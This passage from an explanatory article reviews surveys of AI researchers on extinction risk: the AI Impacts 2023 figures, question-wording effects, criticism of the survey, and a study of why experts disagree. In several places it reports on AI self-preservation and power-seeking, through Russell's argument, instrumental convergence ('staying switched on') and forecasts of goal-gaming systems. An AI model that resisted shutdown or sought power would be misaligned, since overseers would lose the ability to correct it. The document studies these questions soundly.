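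Other groups have published newer forecasts, but on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The benchmark comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance of a model reaching that level by 2030. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 2037 for the general public. A model could reach that level and still be far from HLMI, which also covers surgery, house wiring and all other work that people do for a living.

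## The surveys: how much risk researchers see

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of some outcomes short of it, was 5%. This is the survey's most quoted result, but it is quoted as the chance of extinction alone. AI Impacts asked about these outcomes in four ways, and the mean answers ranged from 9% to 19%.

### Four questions about very bad outcomes

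Nearly every respondent answered a question about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The question gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Each respondent also received one of three other questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The first version asked about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and the second about human inability to control advanced AI causing it. The third repeated the first but set a limit of 100 years. Grace and colleagues reported these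 results:

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Mostly the same people answered both kinds of question, but their mean answer was 9% for the long-run question and about 17% across the other three. One might expect the long-run figure to be higher, because only that question assumes that HLMI will exist. Perhaps respondents gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

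### Why the means are so much higher than the medians

Most respondents gave low answers, but a minority gave very high ones, which raised the mean without changing the median. If ten people answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, close to the real results for the question on AI advances. If the person who said 80% had said 10%, the mean would drop to 9.3% and the median would still be 5%.

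The real answers were similarly spread out. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, and one in ten respondents in 2023 gave them at least a 25% chance.

The median is the middle respondent's answer. The mean is more useful to someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right and wants to combine their answers into one probability. A headline that gives only the 5% median leaves out the minority who think a catastrophe is fairly likely.

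### A higher answer for a narrower event

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability in the control question cannot be higher than the probability in the broader question. But the median answer was 10% for the control question and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves.

The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be due to noise or to the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a picture they already have. A story about humans losing control of AI may be easier to picture than an unspecified disaster.

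Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version, but it is less convincing for the larger 2023 samples. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.5 points, so the wording probably affected the answers.

The effect is smaller than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. On the broad question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% on the control question, and that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

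The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Respondents who see a serious risk may expect it to come mostly within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

### Optimism and concern in the same answers

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

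Most AI researchers are optimistic, but most also see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Changes since 2016

The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These declines may not reflect growing confidence, because the mean was also 9% in 2016 and the median was 5% in all three surveys.

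Answers to the direct questions on extinction did not fall by a comparable amount. The mean for the question about AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the one about loss of control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The 2022 samples were small, but the 95% interval for the change in the first mean runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, so a five-point fall is unlikely.

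The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in the 2016 survey to 10% in the next, and was 10% again in the third.

### Nearer harms

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 people in 2023 how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for worse economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

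A person might call a development concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these reasons apart from the answers, so the ranking does not show that respondents thought false information would do more harm than a catastrophe.

Extinction is much less prominent in researchers' answers about their main worry. Ananya Karanam of University College London reported that only 3% of the researchers in another survey were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More chose malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Karanam called this a corrective to media hype about existential risk, but it is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

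### What respondents expected of advanced AI

How dangerous HLMI would be depends partly on how quickly AI improves afterwards, since faster improvement would leave people less time to correct mistakes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

Respondents also predicted what some of the best AI systems would be like in 2043. Most (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the eleven traits in the survey, only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. This trait is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction.

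Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

### Safety research and the pace of progress

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included policy research and work on making models easier to understand, so a respondent could support more safety research without worrying about extinction.

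Answers about one particular safety problem were more mixed. The survey summarized AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that a system may sacrifice something people care about if its goal omits it, and that a capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

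Of the 671 people who answered a question about concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought these concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose much slower), 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress (including 16% who chose much faster).

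### Criticism of the questions

In January 2024, several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that they promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat and objected to being told to assume that HLMI would be built. The three extinction questions did not include that assumption but had higher means than the question that did, so the assumption can't explain the high figures.

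Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers see an existential risk, and that different concerns all add to the case for being careful. Her reply defends asking the question, but the answers are still vague, because two people who say 5% may be thinking of very different disasters.

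Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, which has given much attention to existential risk from AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace wrote that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please funders. Much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the team slanted the results, but funders' interests could still affect which subjects are surveyed.

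Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out two leading conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts did not invite researchers who publish only at those conferences, so the survey does not cover their views. Mitchell also suspected that senior researchers were less likely to reply. Seniority made only a modest difference to the answers: 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field.

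Researchers concerned about AI risk may also have been more likely to respond. But the median answer to the extinction questions was still 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents with a special interest in the subject therefore do not account for that figure.

### Can researchers estimate such a risk?

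Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk properly. Grace largely agrees and wrote in the *FAQ* that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. But she argued that the answers still matter because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Superforecasters have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts. These figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' results, which include disempowerment as well as extinction.

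Karger and colleagues also found that wording can greatly change estimates of small risks. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, enough to turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events.

Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers' technical training may make them less susceptible to this effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with such probabilities, gave higher estimates. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. But people may think about the subject a lot because they are already worried. The paper's figures for the long-run question don't clarify this because they contradict each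 other. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in another, that group's median is 5%.

The objection is more serious for the median than for the mean. If everyone who answered 5% or less on the question about AI advances meant zero, the median would fall to zero or not much above it, but the mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than about 13%. The mean would fall by more than half only if the effect also applied to people who gave answers such as 20% or 50%. AI Impacts did not test for this effect by showing some researchers examples of very small probabilities.

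### Why experts disagree

AI Impacts measured disagreement about risk but did little to explain it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Respondents in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

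Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

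Field offers only weak evidence for the suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, 9% of the sample, may account for part of the correlation, because they know these terms from their work and were far more concerned than the others. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. A short passage is a limited test, but the result doesn't support the idea that more information would settle the disagreement.

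A live event had a larger effect on a very different group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled people at a Harvard talk where Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

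These people had chosen to attend a talk about the danger and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates are not comparable with the researchers' 5%. Before the talk, the estimates of those who knew more about the subject did not differ significantly from those of people who knew less, unlike in Field's survey.
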